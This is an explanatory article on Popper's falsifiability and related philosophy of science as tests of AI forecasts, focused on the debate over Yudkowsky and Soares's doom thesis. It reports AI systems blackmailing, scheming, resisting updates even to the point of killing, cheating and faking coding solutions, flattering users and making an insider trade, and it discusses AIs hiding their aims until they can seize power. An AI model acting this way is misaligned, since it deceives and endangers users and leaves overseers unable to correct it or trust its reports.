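# Falsifiability, track records and scenarios as tests of forecasts about AI

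## Falsifiability and the kinds of claim made about AI's future

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) range from small, checkable ones, such as the score a system will reach on a named test by December, to very large ones, such as the claim that machines will one day replace humanity. People who argue about the large ones often dismiss each other's claims as unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict them. Sceptics say this about warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and those who give the warnings say it about assurances that all will be well. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where it has a narrower meaning than it usually has in these arguments.

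### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability as the mark of empirical science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck as a young man by the contrast between Einstein's theory of relativity and the psychological theories of Freud and Adler. Relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, which seemed very improbable to anyone who assumed Newton's physics, and a bad result from Arthur Eddington's 1919 test would have counted heavily against it. No such test threatened Freud's and Adler's theories, because their followers could fit any human behaviour into them. In Popper's view, Marxism had made real predictions, but when these failed its adherents changed the theory to fit the facts.

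In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) required a scientific theory to be refutable by experience. He proposed this criterion to separate empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics, a task he called the problem of demarcation. The logical positivists held instead that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. Popper objected that this excludes the laws of nature, because a law is a universal statement, about all ravens or all electric charges, and no finite number of observations entails it. However many black ravens people count, the next may be white, but a single white raven is enough to show that not all ravens are black.

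Popper compared natural laws to prohibitions. The conservation of energy amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. One sighting would prove a "there is" statement such as "There are white ravens", but a failed search cannot refute it, because the searchers cannot have looked everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a statement that is scientific by the positivists' test but not by Popper's.

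Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, showed that an unfalsifiable claim becomes testable when it is made more specific. Nobody can refute the claim that a pearl ten times larger than the next largest exists somewhere, because it might always be where nobody has looked. But anyone can test the claim that the pearl is in a particular box at a particular moment by opening the box. Similarly, a claim that something will happen some day cannot be refuted, because it might always happen later, but adding a deadline makes it refutable.

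Popper was careful about what follows when a claim fails his test. Falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", he wrote, and he complained that critics kept attributing the other view to him. He credited speculative atomism, which was metaphysics by his standard, with having helped science along. Nor did he think people must suspend judgement on irrefutable claims. Nobody can refute the claim that some Latin formula, properly pronounced, cures all diseases, because nobody can try every formula in every manner of speaking it. Popper thought it reasonable to believe the claim false all the same, given what people know about disease. So to call a claim unfalsifiable is to report that one kind of test will not work on it, which leaves open whether it is true and whether anyone should act on it. (Many philosophers doubt that even science runs on Popper's criterion.)

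### Prediction and prophecy

People often confuse the criterion with another of Popper's distinctions, between scientific prediction and historical prophecy. Popper argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, a boiler will explode under certain physical conditions, and a black market will develop if a government controls prices during a shortage and cannot effectively punish offenders. Once the condition is known to hold, the prediction becomes unconditional, so a physician who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict the rash. Popper held that prophecies about the course of history have no such backing, and Marxism was his main example. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system repeats itself and empty space isolates it from outside interference. Modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so the predictability of eclipses is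 no reason to expect that revolutions can be predicted.

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* contains two further arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The first is that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it and may reverse when they change. Popper listed technical progress among the trends that people are tempted to treat as laws. The second is that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. To the extent that history depends on knowledge not yet discovered, then, nobody can predict it scientifically. Both arguments apply directly to AI forecasting, much of which extends a trend in technical progress and tries to anticipate what researchers will find, so Popper would presumably have considered most of it prophecy.

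A prophecy with a date on it is falsifiable. Popper's own example of an empirical statement is "It will rain here tomorrow", which a person may assert because of a dream. The statement meets his criterion because an observation could contradict it, whereas his complaint about prophecy concerns whether the speaker has any grounds for it. In arguments about AI, critics tend to call a claim "unfalsifiable" either because no observation could contradict it or because the speaker has no grounds for it, so it helps to ask which they mean.

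### Four kinds of claim

Claims about the future of AI differ in what an observer could check, and when. The most clear-cut claims give a number and a date. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the prediction market Manifold, users bet play money in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on the highest score that Epoch AI will have reported by 31 December 2026, which anyone can look up after that date. The prices serve as probabilities. At one point they implied a 29% chance of a score between 170 and 175, the most likely band, and a 1.8% chance of a score under 155. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast 169.

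Even here, someone has to judge the outcome. The market's rules let the person who settles the question adjust the scores if Epoch AI changes what they mean, or declare the result ambiguous. Cotra had also forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that she first concluded this forecast had clearly failed, then found the case less clear. This fits Popper's view of observation reports. He compared accepting one to a jury's verdict, which people reach by rules and may later overturn.

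Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to falsify. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date for the same even chance was 2028 among superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public. If no such system exists at the start of 2031, that won't contradict the expert's forecast, which gave this outcome a 50% chance too. Strictly, an outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Observers can still check whether events happen about as often as a forecaster's probabilities implied, but they need a long record of forecasts that includes the misses.

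Undated claims are much older than computers. In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". It is reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) as "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler wrote that machines were gaining on people day by day and that their supremacy over the world was "simply a question of time". Because he gave no date, the claim could one day be confirmed but never refuted, and the 163 years since have not brought it any closer to refutation.

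Two years later Butler took the other side in the same newspaper. He argued that machines were extra limbs of the human body and that it was a mistake to expect them to triumph over mankind. He relied on a different account of what machines are, since he had no failed prediction to cite. This is roughly how Popper thought people should discuss irrefutable theories. They can ask what problem a theory was meant to solve, whether it solves that problem better than its rivals do, and whether it conflicts with other theories they need.

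Forecasters can also make a claim easier to test by specifying an event and a date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looked back at a survey on AI progress in 2025, whose organisers had asked when AIs would be better than humans at every cognitive task. The median answer was 2030. This closely resembles Butler's claim, but an observer now knows what to look for and in which year to start looking.

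A conditional claim specifies a condition instead of a date. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The claim has the form that Popper found in ordinary science, and it does rule something out, namely that people could still be alive long after a superintelligence was built. But it doesn't say how soon everyone would die, so a critic who pointed to ten safe years could be told that the deaths were still to come. Until someone builds such a system, no observation can decisively test the claim. Engineers know when boilers explode because many have exploded under many conditions, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. If people heed the warning, nobody ever will, and the claim will have served its purpose without being tested.

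Some claims are hard to test because the event that would confirm them is a catastrophe. About half of the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* dealt with benchmarks, and the rest with effects on the world, including humans losing control of AI. Cotra also gave loss of control a small chance in her forecasts for 2026. Such a claim can have a date and a probability, just as a forecast about a benchmark can. But if the loss of control were permanent, there might be nobody left in a position to mark the forecast correct. A year in which nothing happens doesn't refute a forecast that gave the event a 2% chance. Waiting for confirmation would also defeat the purpose, since people make such forecasts in order to prevent the event.

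### How evidence moves a probability

If observations could only refute claims, they could not test most of these. Popper came close to that view, since he denied that successful tests could make a theory even probable. In practice, forecasters side with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom Popper quoted as a spokesman for the opposing view that science never arrives at truth or falsity, only at degrees of probability between them.

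A probability in their sense is a number for how strongly someone expects an event. Evidence is any observation that is more probable if the event is coming than if it isn't, or the reverse. Take Popper's rain again. Suppose that it rains on 25 days in every 100, and that dark clouds appear on 15 of those 25 mornings and on 15 of the 75 mornings before dry days. Someone who wakes to dark clouds should raise the chance of rain from 25% to 50%, because half of all cloudy mornings lead to rain. The clouds have refuted nothing, and plenty of cloudy mornings turn out dry. They are three times as probable before rain (60% against 20%), and this figure, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. The general rule uses odds:

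odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Here the odds of rain go from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 3.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards on market prices. One question in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* was whether an AI would score at least 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The price was 86% in one snapshot and 99% in a later one, a move from odds of about 6 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1. Traders treated whatever news arrived in between as about 16 times as probable if the answer was going to be yes as if it was going to be no. Another question was whether the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR would exceed 20 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Over the same interval, the price on that question went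 from 89% to 96%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.

Observations can help decide between rival views only if the views lead people to expect different things. Butler attached no rate to his prophecy, so a quiet decade is about as probable if he was right as if he was wrong, and it changes the odds very little. Forecasts of catastrophe can be slow to test even when they include rates. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. A year without one has a probability of 99% on the optimist's view and 90% on the pessimist's, a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it takes about 24 such years to shift the odds tenfold towards the optimist. A single catastrophe would shift them tenfold towards the pessimist, but too late for the information to be of much use.

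A claim that cannot be tested on its own can sometimes be tested through the theory behind it, and Popper described an example. Chemists had searched in vain for the element with atomic number 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The bare claim that the element existed gave them nothing to test, but they could check other consequences of the theory. Someone who expects a distant AI catastrophe may likewise hold a theory that predicts things we could observe sooner and more safely, and critics can fairly ask whether they do.

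People can test a forecast about a benchmark by waiting for the result and applying a scoring rule. Other claims are harder to test because they have no date, depend on a condition that nobody has met, or involve a test that might leave no survivors. People can discard such a claim, link it to shorter-term predictions, or reason through it step by step as a scenario, which is an account of one way the future could go. They disagree about which of these responses suits which kind of claim.

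## The case for demanding predictions that could fail

Much of the recent argument about testability concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The main current technique is gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step so that its output scores better on some measure. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shapes what an AI does during training but does not determine why the AI does it.

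*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page of the book's online appendix, describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might also come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours. The page predicts a jumble of such preferences. Any of them would get the barn painted, so the differences would show only in new circumstances, such as when the AI was much smarter or had more control over its surroundings. The page compares this to evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce and produced a species that invented birth control. It concludes that a superintelligence would have aims that share little with ours and would kill us while pursuing them.

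### What the critics ask for

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory about current training methods should have implications for the systems those methods have already produced. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and open by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they are not neutral. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, and they ask only for testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". Popper's hafnium example followed the same pattern.

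Barnett and colleagues find almost nothing of this kind in the book. By their count, the chapter that argues for misalignment (AIs having aims that their developers did not intend) contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words of stories about an invented AI company, but it cites practically no experiments. They think everyday experience is evidence against the chapter's argument. Millions of people use AIs daily, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

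Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this experience counts for much. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the appendix, they argue that an AI's friendly assurances reveal little about its internal state, because its developers trained it to give them. They add that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would turn out badly for people if a powerful AI pursued them hard. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they warn against assuming that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is "95 percent nice".

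Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, nobody should take seriously the hypothesis that the cookies are poisoned rather than a generous gift. This holds even if one could argue that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous. They think the same goes for the hypothesis that today's AIs are hiding murderous motives.

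The analogy works well against the argument from the number of possible goals, since a long list of sinister motives doesn't matter if each is very improbable. It works less well against the point about training. Cookies are good evidence of kindness partly because unkind people seldom bake for their colleagues. If the company had spent years dismissing everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an AI with kind motives and an AI with odd ones could both have passed the same training, so friendliness in familiar conditions has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

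The support for the claim that an AI with bad aims would also hide them on purpose is so far partly theoretical. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) grades the premises of the argument for AI risk by the kind of evidence behind them. One premise is that a misaligned AI would conceal its aims until it could overpower people. The paper cites empirical evidence that AIs have situational awareness, meaning roughly that they can recognise what they are and their circumstances. It cites theory and logic for the claim that a misaligned AI with this awareness would conceal its aims.

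The critics also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fit their theory to the data afterwards. The two were writing about AI alignment well before language models appeared. Barnett and colleagues say they foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and that they respond to each piece of unwelcome news by saying their theory was compatible with it all along. The critics write that the two are either reinterpreting their old claims or that the claims were always too vague to conflict with anything. Popper made the same complaint about the followers of Freud and Adler. Barnett and colleagues call the method theology, by which they mean more than that it is wrong. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, though it is also wrong, because it starts from observations.

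Some people who share the book's outlook say they always expected weak AIs to behave well. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to seize power. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody on their side expected friendly AIs. But the AI in Bostrom's scenario behaves well as part of a strategy, so good behaviour today fits the scenario only if today's AIs have such a strategy, and the critics see no sign that they do.

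### Alien drives or human failings

The appendix does contain evidence about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases there:

- An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, tried to write self-propagating malware and left itself secret notes.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
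- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's model Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic, or flattering, after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They write that the list looks "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts" and quite unlike what people should expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues think a theory of "human drives" fits the cases better and is less frightening. They find all six behaviours distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a human being, and they stress that such behaviour is rare.

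The two sides are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. The six cases would be surprising if it were easy to make AIs nice, so they are evidence against that view. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI's motives are alien or human, because an AI with alien motives that had learned from human writing would probably also blackmail and flatter in recognisably human ways. Barnett and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the cases support their own side. The cases would do so only if they were clearly less probable under alien motives than under human ones.

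Even a single case can look human or alien depending on which part one considers. S.K., a user of the LessWrong forum who annotated the essay, looked at what had prompted Grok's behavior. An instruction attributed to xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". What Grok then wrote was familiar from human history, but almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler.

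The human theory should rule out behaviour that people never show, and language models may already have shown some. According to the appendix, conversations between several models can turn into strange gibberish, and GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models judge to be delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models share. Barnett and colleagues discuss only one such behaviour, the strange responses that users provoke with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make an AI break its rules. They reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate among inputs chosen to trip it up. A defender of the human theory could add that bad prose reflects a lack of skill rather than motives. But the human theory will fit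 whatever happens if its defenders attribute all human-looking behaviour to drives and dismiss the rest as glitches.

The alien theory rules out some outcomes, though fewer than its proponents suggest. They name edge cases as the place to look, and they expect the weird behaviour seen there to become more prominent as AIs get smarter and change their surroundings. So if each new generation of AIs behaved better than the last in stranger and more stressful tests, that ought to count against the theory. The two theories differ on this trend, which people can measure. Barnett and colleagues think something like it has already happened, since language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

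Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a rate for AI-induced psychosis, and they leave room to explain away contrary evidence. They write that lessons from current models may not carry over to a superintelligence, because a new breakthrough might replace the current designs or AIs might start modifying themselves. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will eventually get AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If more psychosis confirms the theory and less psychosis only shows that the weirdness is hidden, then psychosis rates can't test the theory.

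The six cases are evidence for the alien theory only if a clean record would have been evidence against it. Suppose that such a list had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if the alien theory is true, and a 30% chance if niceness is easy. The appearance of the list then triples the odds in favour of the alien theory. If no such cases had turned up, the likelihood ratio would have been 10% to 70%, and the odds would have fallen to a seventh of what they were. With numbers like these, the theory would have passed a test it could have failed. The critics want someone to write the numbers down before the result is known.

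An optimist's essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, offers a falsifiable hypothesis about why a model made an insider trade in an experiment. The writer suspected that the model had no reason to think the humans minded, since real trading companies also take calculated risks with the law. If so, clear instructions should determine whether it misbehaves. Further on in the experimenters' paper, the writer found that instructions strongly discouraging or encouraging the behaviour had moved its rate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. This is good evidence about that experiment, but the hypothesis doesn't hold for all misbehaviour. The notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix cite a user, Andrew Marble, who found that Claude went back to faking its solutions to coding problems after he had caught it and told it to stop.

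A third theory may be easier to test than the other two. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), subtitled "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment", proposes that models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about misbehaving AIs. The researchers measure misalignment with short scenarios about advanced AI, each of which offers one aligned and one misaligned answer. If the theory is right, changing how AIs behave in the training text should also change the model's answers. Neither the alien theory nor the human theory requires this.

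Even if the human theory is right, that may not be very reassuring. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats the imitation of human drives as a danger in itself, because a language model may pick up self-preservation in ways that nobody controls. When a reader reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues, however, had argued that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people.

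In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith thinks the worry about alien drives has force but finds it less troubling than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. His main reason is that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that we would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. If he is right, an AI could be somewhat alien and still safe enough to use.

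### Confident models and precise predictions

Barnett had made a similar complaint a year earlier. In 2024 MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would try to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. Barnett commented that several people there seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused, whereas he put it below 20%. He was frustrated that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about the time before the catastrophe, meaning predictions that follow from their theory and that rival theories do not already make. He argued that a model good enough to support such sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly yield some novel predictions, which other people could then use to check the model.

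The word "novel" matters because a theory gains little from predicting what everyone expects. One commenter on the reposted essay recalled someone crediting MIRI or Yudkowsky with foreseeing how today's models go wrong. The commenter disagreed, citing a 1998 study in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. AI researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that a system may maximise its score in ways its designers did not intend. More examples would be no special credit to MIRI's theory, though they do count against anyone who thought the problem had gone away.

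*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a LessWrong post about extinction-level risks ("x-risks"), proposes that OpenAI make public, falsifiable claims about its ability to control its AI, so that a failure would be impossible to deny. The claims would have to bear on whether extreme safety measures were necessary, and a company would have to be willing to make them. The post's author could not think of any and left this as an open problem. In the comments, a user called 1a3orn replied that people who worry about AI did not need to wait for OpenAI. They could make surprising predictions of their own, about the future or about how future AIs will work, "apart from 'we're all going to die.'"

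A later comment defending 1a3orn's position took MIRI as the central example. As far as the commenter could tell, MIRI claimed a chance of doom above 99% on the strength of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence, yet made no unusual predictions about intelligence before doom. If someone's understanding of intelligence is good enough to give 99%, the commenter argued, it should also give some tight predictions about earlier events. The discussion went on to asteroids. If an astronomer announced that one would hit the Earth, we would want to know where in the sky to look for it before we all moved into bunkers. And people who skipped such checks when a prophet announced the end of the world have sometimes sold all their possessions for nothing. (Others in the discussion answered that optimists had made no distinctive predictions either, so the same charge applied to them.)

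Someone can be highly confident in an outcome without knowing how it will come about. According to one participant in the discussion of MIRI's announcement, Soares regards his case as disjunctive, meaning he sees several separate routes to disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 37% chance of happening, disaster would be 99% likely, even though each route alone would probably not happen. This weakens the demand for a precise story about the path, but it is still reasonable to demand testable predictions. Someone who sees ten routes should be able to name early signs for at least some of them, and about four of the ten should be under way before the disaster happens.

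Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives Covid forecasting as an example of better-supported prediction. Forecasters put data on hospital admissions and case severity into epidemiological models, and they could compare the results with actual deaths. No comparable model links what researchers now know about AI to a figure such as a 15% chance of extinction. They may know that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave more widely, but they can't infer from this how well future safety methods will generalise or how governments will respond. The objection applies equally to low numbers, so Barnett also needs another basis for his figure of under 20%. He relies on the general record of technology, which he thinks makes doom improbable to begin with.

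The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a simpler objection. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks prominent people's arguments into premises and compares them, he holds that arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable speculation without testable content. The paper contrasts this with Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape, which includes premises anyone can check, such as that companies train AIs on computers connected to the internet. The argument therefore has some testable content, but a sceptic can accept that the computers are online and still expect no catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues' objection is stronger because they ask for predictions on which the two sides would differ.

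### Endpoints and paths

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky replies that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a "cop-out", since forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Others in the discussion under MIRI's announcement defended Yudkowsky with examples. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction although they can hardly observe the unstable stages on the way. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. People can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, will beat them even though they can't predict its moves. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, because birds do, centuries before anyone knew what a working aeroplane would look like.

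Another defender pointed out that scientists can make reasonable predictions of the climate in 2100 but not of the weather in two months. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event. The analogy would support Yudkowsky only if the climate of 2040 were harder to predict than the climate of 2100. Another critic noted that people who forecast the climate for 2100 nearly always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 as well. Similarly, people who expected Covid to infect millions within five months also had some idea of how many it would infect within two. They could not have said how hard it would be to make a vaccine, just as an astronomer who foresees an asteroid strike may not know the asteroid's colour. This critic accepted that nobody can predict everything along the way, and asked only for some predictions specific to the theory.

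Barnett agreed that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. He said chemistry offers strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect a reaction to settle into equilibrium. He had yet to see a comparable reason to think that advanced AI leads to one particular end state, more or less regardless of how people develop it. Even with such a reason, showing that everyone is dead in that end state would take more evidence. He thought the chess analogy left too much unspecified. It assumes that all of humanity is one player and all AIs are the other, that only one side can win, and that the AI wants to. It also leaves unclear whether winning means killing everyone or merely ending up with more resources.

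Barnett objected to the claim that doom was more than 80% likely this century without a pause. He did not dispute that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous. Da Vinci could learn from birds that human flight was possible, but not that it would take about four hundred years or whether the first passengers would survive.

The other examples also depend on experience with the path. People trust Stockfish to win because it has won so many games. Physicists can be sure that the atom will decay within the hour because they have watched half of large samples of such atoms decay in the first minute. Although they can't predict when a particular atom will decay, they can predict what fraction of a sample will remain after one, two or ten minutes, and anyone with a detector can check.

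## The case that falsifiability is the wrong test

Philosophers of science have criticised falsifiability since about the time Popper proposed it as a criterion, and people who worry about AI have added their own objections. If these objections are sound, showing that a forecast is unfalsifiable does not show that anything is wrong with it. But the objections vary in strength, and several are more effective against the wording of the criterion than against the reasons for wanting it.

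### Forecasts that no outcome contradicts

A forecast of 30% or 70% is compatible with every outcome, so applying Popper's criterion literally would mean preferring forecasters who claim to be certain. Yudkowsky makes this point in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. The scheme's spokesperson promises investors 144% of their money back after two years, as earlier investors received. A sceptic answers that the scheme might collapse within two years or might last longer. The spokesperson calls this answer unfalsifiable, and strictly speaking it is. A collapse would refute the spokesperson's promise, but if the investors are paid, the sceptic can still say that the collapse is yet to come.

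Yudkowsky then gives a simpler example, in which one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss has a 50% chance of refuting the second theory and no chance of refuting the first, but that is no reason to assume that every coin lying in the street has two heads. He concludes that it is convenient for a belief to be easy to falsify, but that this is only one virtue among several, and some true beliefs lack it.

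This is a sound objection to the criterion as Popper worded it, but evidence can still count against the fair-coin theory. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair and are certain if it always lands heads. Someone who started at even odds between the two should therefore end up 99.9% sure that the coin isn't fair. Popper saw the difficulty and suggested that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. This works less well for AI forecasts than for coins, because people can toss a coin as often as they like, while most AI forecasts concern events that happen once. But even one event can be strong evidence against a forecast. If a forecaster gave an event 2%, a rival gave it 50%, and it happens, the odds shift 25-fold towards the rival. So people can test a probabilistic forecast, provided that the forecaster wrote the probability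 down.

Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, which causes a further problem for forecasting. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, reports an objection by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If passing a test shows only that a theory has done well so far, it gives us no reason to rely on the theory's next prediction. Someone choosing between two unrefuted forecasts needs such a reason.

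The spokesperson in Yudkowsky's dialogue represents people who infer that a superintelligence will behave well because today's AIs do. A reviewer of the dialogue on LessWrong doubted that anyone really argues this way. The reviewer did not accept Barnett and colleagues as an example, because they engage with the theory they reject.

### Bad claims that pass the test

Another objection is that falsifiability is too easy to achieve. Norton cites nineteenth-century flat-Earth books, which described a disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. The southern tips of Africa and South America would be much further apart on such a disc than on a globe, and any sailor could check the distance. The theory was therefore falsifiable but preposterous, because centuries of measurement already contradicted it. Dowsing, the practice of searching for underground water with a stick,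 is also falsifiable, and in 1986 a German government ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers.

Norton thinks the criterion has also misled scientists who used it against creationism. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences declared that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Creationists replied that biologists could refute them by describing a realistic series of steps through which the rotating motor of a bacterium might have evolved. In 2008 the Academy described such a series. It was a good answer, but by giving it the Academy conceded that creationism had been testable. Norton would rather it had asked creationists for their evidence in the first place.

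In a 1983 paper, "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem", the philosopher Larry Laudan complained that Popper's criterion counts as scientific the claims of every crank who is willing to name some observation, however improbable, that would change his mind. His examples included flat-Earthers, astrologers and people who believe the world is about to end. Laudan thought people should ask whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific.

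The same thing can happen with forecasts about AI. A speaker who adds "by the end of 2031" to "AI will kill everyone" has satisfied a critic who demanded only falsifiability, but has no better grounds for the claim than before. The critics in the previous section also want predictions on which the two sides differ, and a date alone doesn't supply those. Someone who keeps adding dates will also keep missing them, and will lose credibility if anyone is keeping count.

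The criterion can also exclude respectable claims. Norton considers the claim that there is an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen. No search could refute it, but chemists reject it because atomic physics leaves no room for another element there. Atomic theory was hard to refute for most of its history, since its supporters said that atoms were too small to detect. Norton thinks this was a fair reason for concern at the time, but that it would have been clumsy to class atomism with the spirits summoned at seances.

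Norton is especially worried about sciences that study the past. Most of the evidence for evolution consists of traces such as fossils, from which biologists work out what happened. The Academy's 2008 book featured one fossil, *Tiktaalik*, very prominently, and he suspects this was because the Academy could present the find as a successful prediction. Someone who argues about AI from the history of earlier technologies is in a similar position to the biologists. We can't judge whether the argument is good by asking whether it predicted anything.

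Norton still sees some use in treating a lack of falsifiability as a symptom. When nothing could refute a claim, he suspects that either the claim has no contact with experience or its supporters have been dodging refutations. He thinks the real fault in both cases is a lack of evidence.

### Who takes the blame for a failed prediction

People can protect a theory from refutation because a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis, since physicists need many others to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of their assumptions is false, but not which one. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to beliefs in general, claiming that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their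 other beliefs.

Scientists are sometimes right to protect a theory by changing another assumption. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory seemed to require. Astronomers dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, worked out where an unknown one would have to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they tried the same thing and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Norton notes that Vulcan did not appear when predicted, and that Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's motion without it. In both cases, astronomers could use the new assumption to work out where to point a telescope. By contrast, when critics objected that no known force could guide a dowser's stick, the physicist William Barrett answered in 1911 by proposing that dowsers were clairvoyant.

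People can often defend a theory about AI from a failed prediction by blaming another assumption. For example, the theory that AIs have alien drives implies bad behaviour in a particular test only if the AI is capable enough to act on its drives, has an opportunity to do so, and doesn't realise that researchers are watching. If the AI behaves well, a defender of the theory can say that one of these conditions wasn't met. Optimists can likewise blame the prompt when an AI behaves badly.

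Duhem and Quine showed that an observation cannot force anyone to give up a particular theory, but some ways of saving a theory are more reasonable than others, and probabilities can show which. Suppose that someone is 60% confident in a theory and 95% confident in the further assumption needed to test it, and that a certain behaviour will appear if both are true and not otherwise. If the behaviour does not appear in the test, their confidence in the theory should fall from 60% to 7%, while their confidence in the assumption should fall only from 95% to 88%. If they had been only 50% confident in the assumption before the test, the same result would have lowered their confidence in the theory only to 43%.

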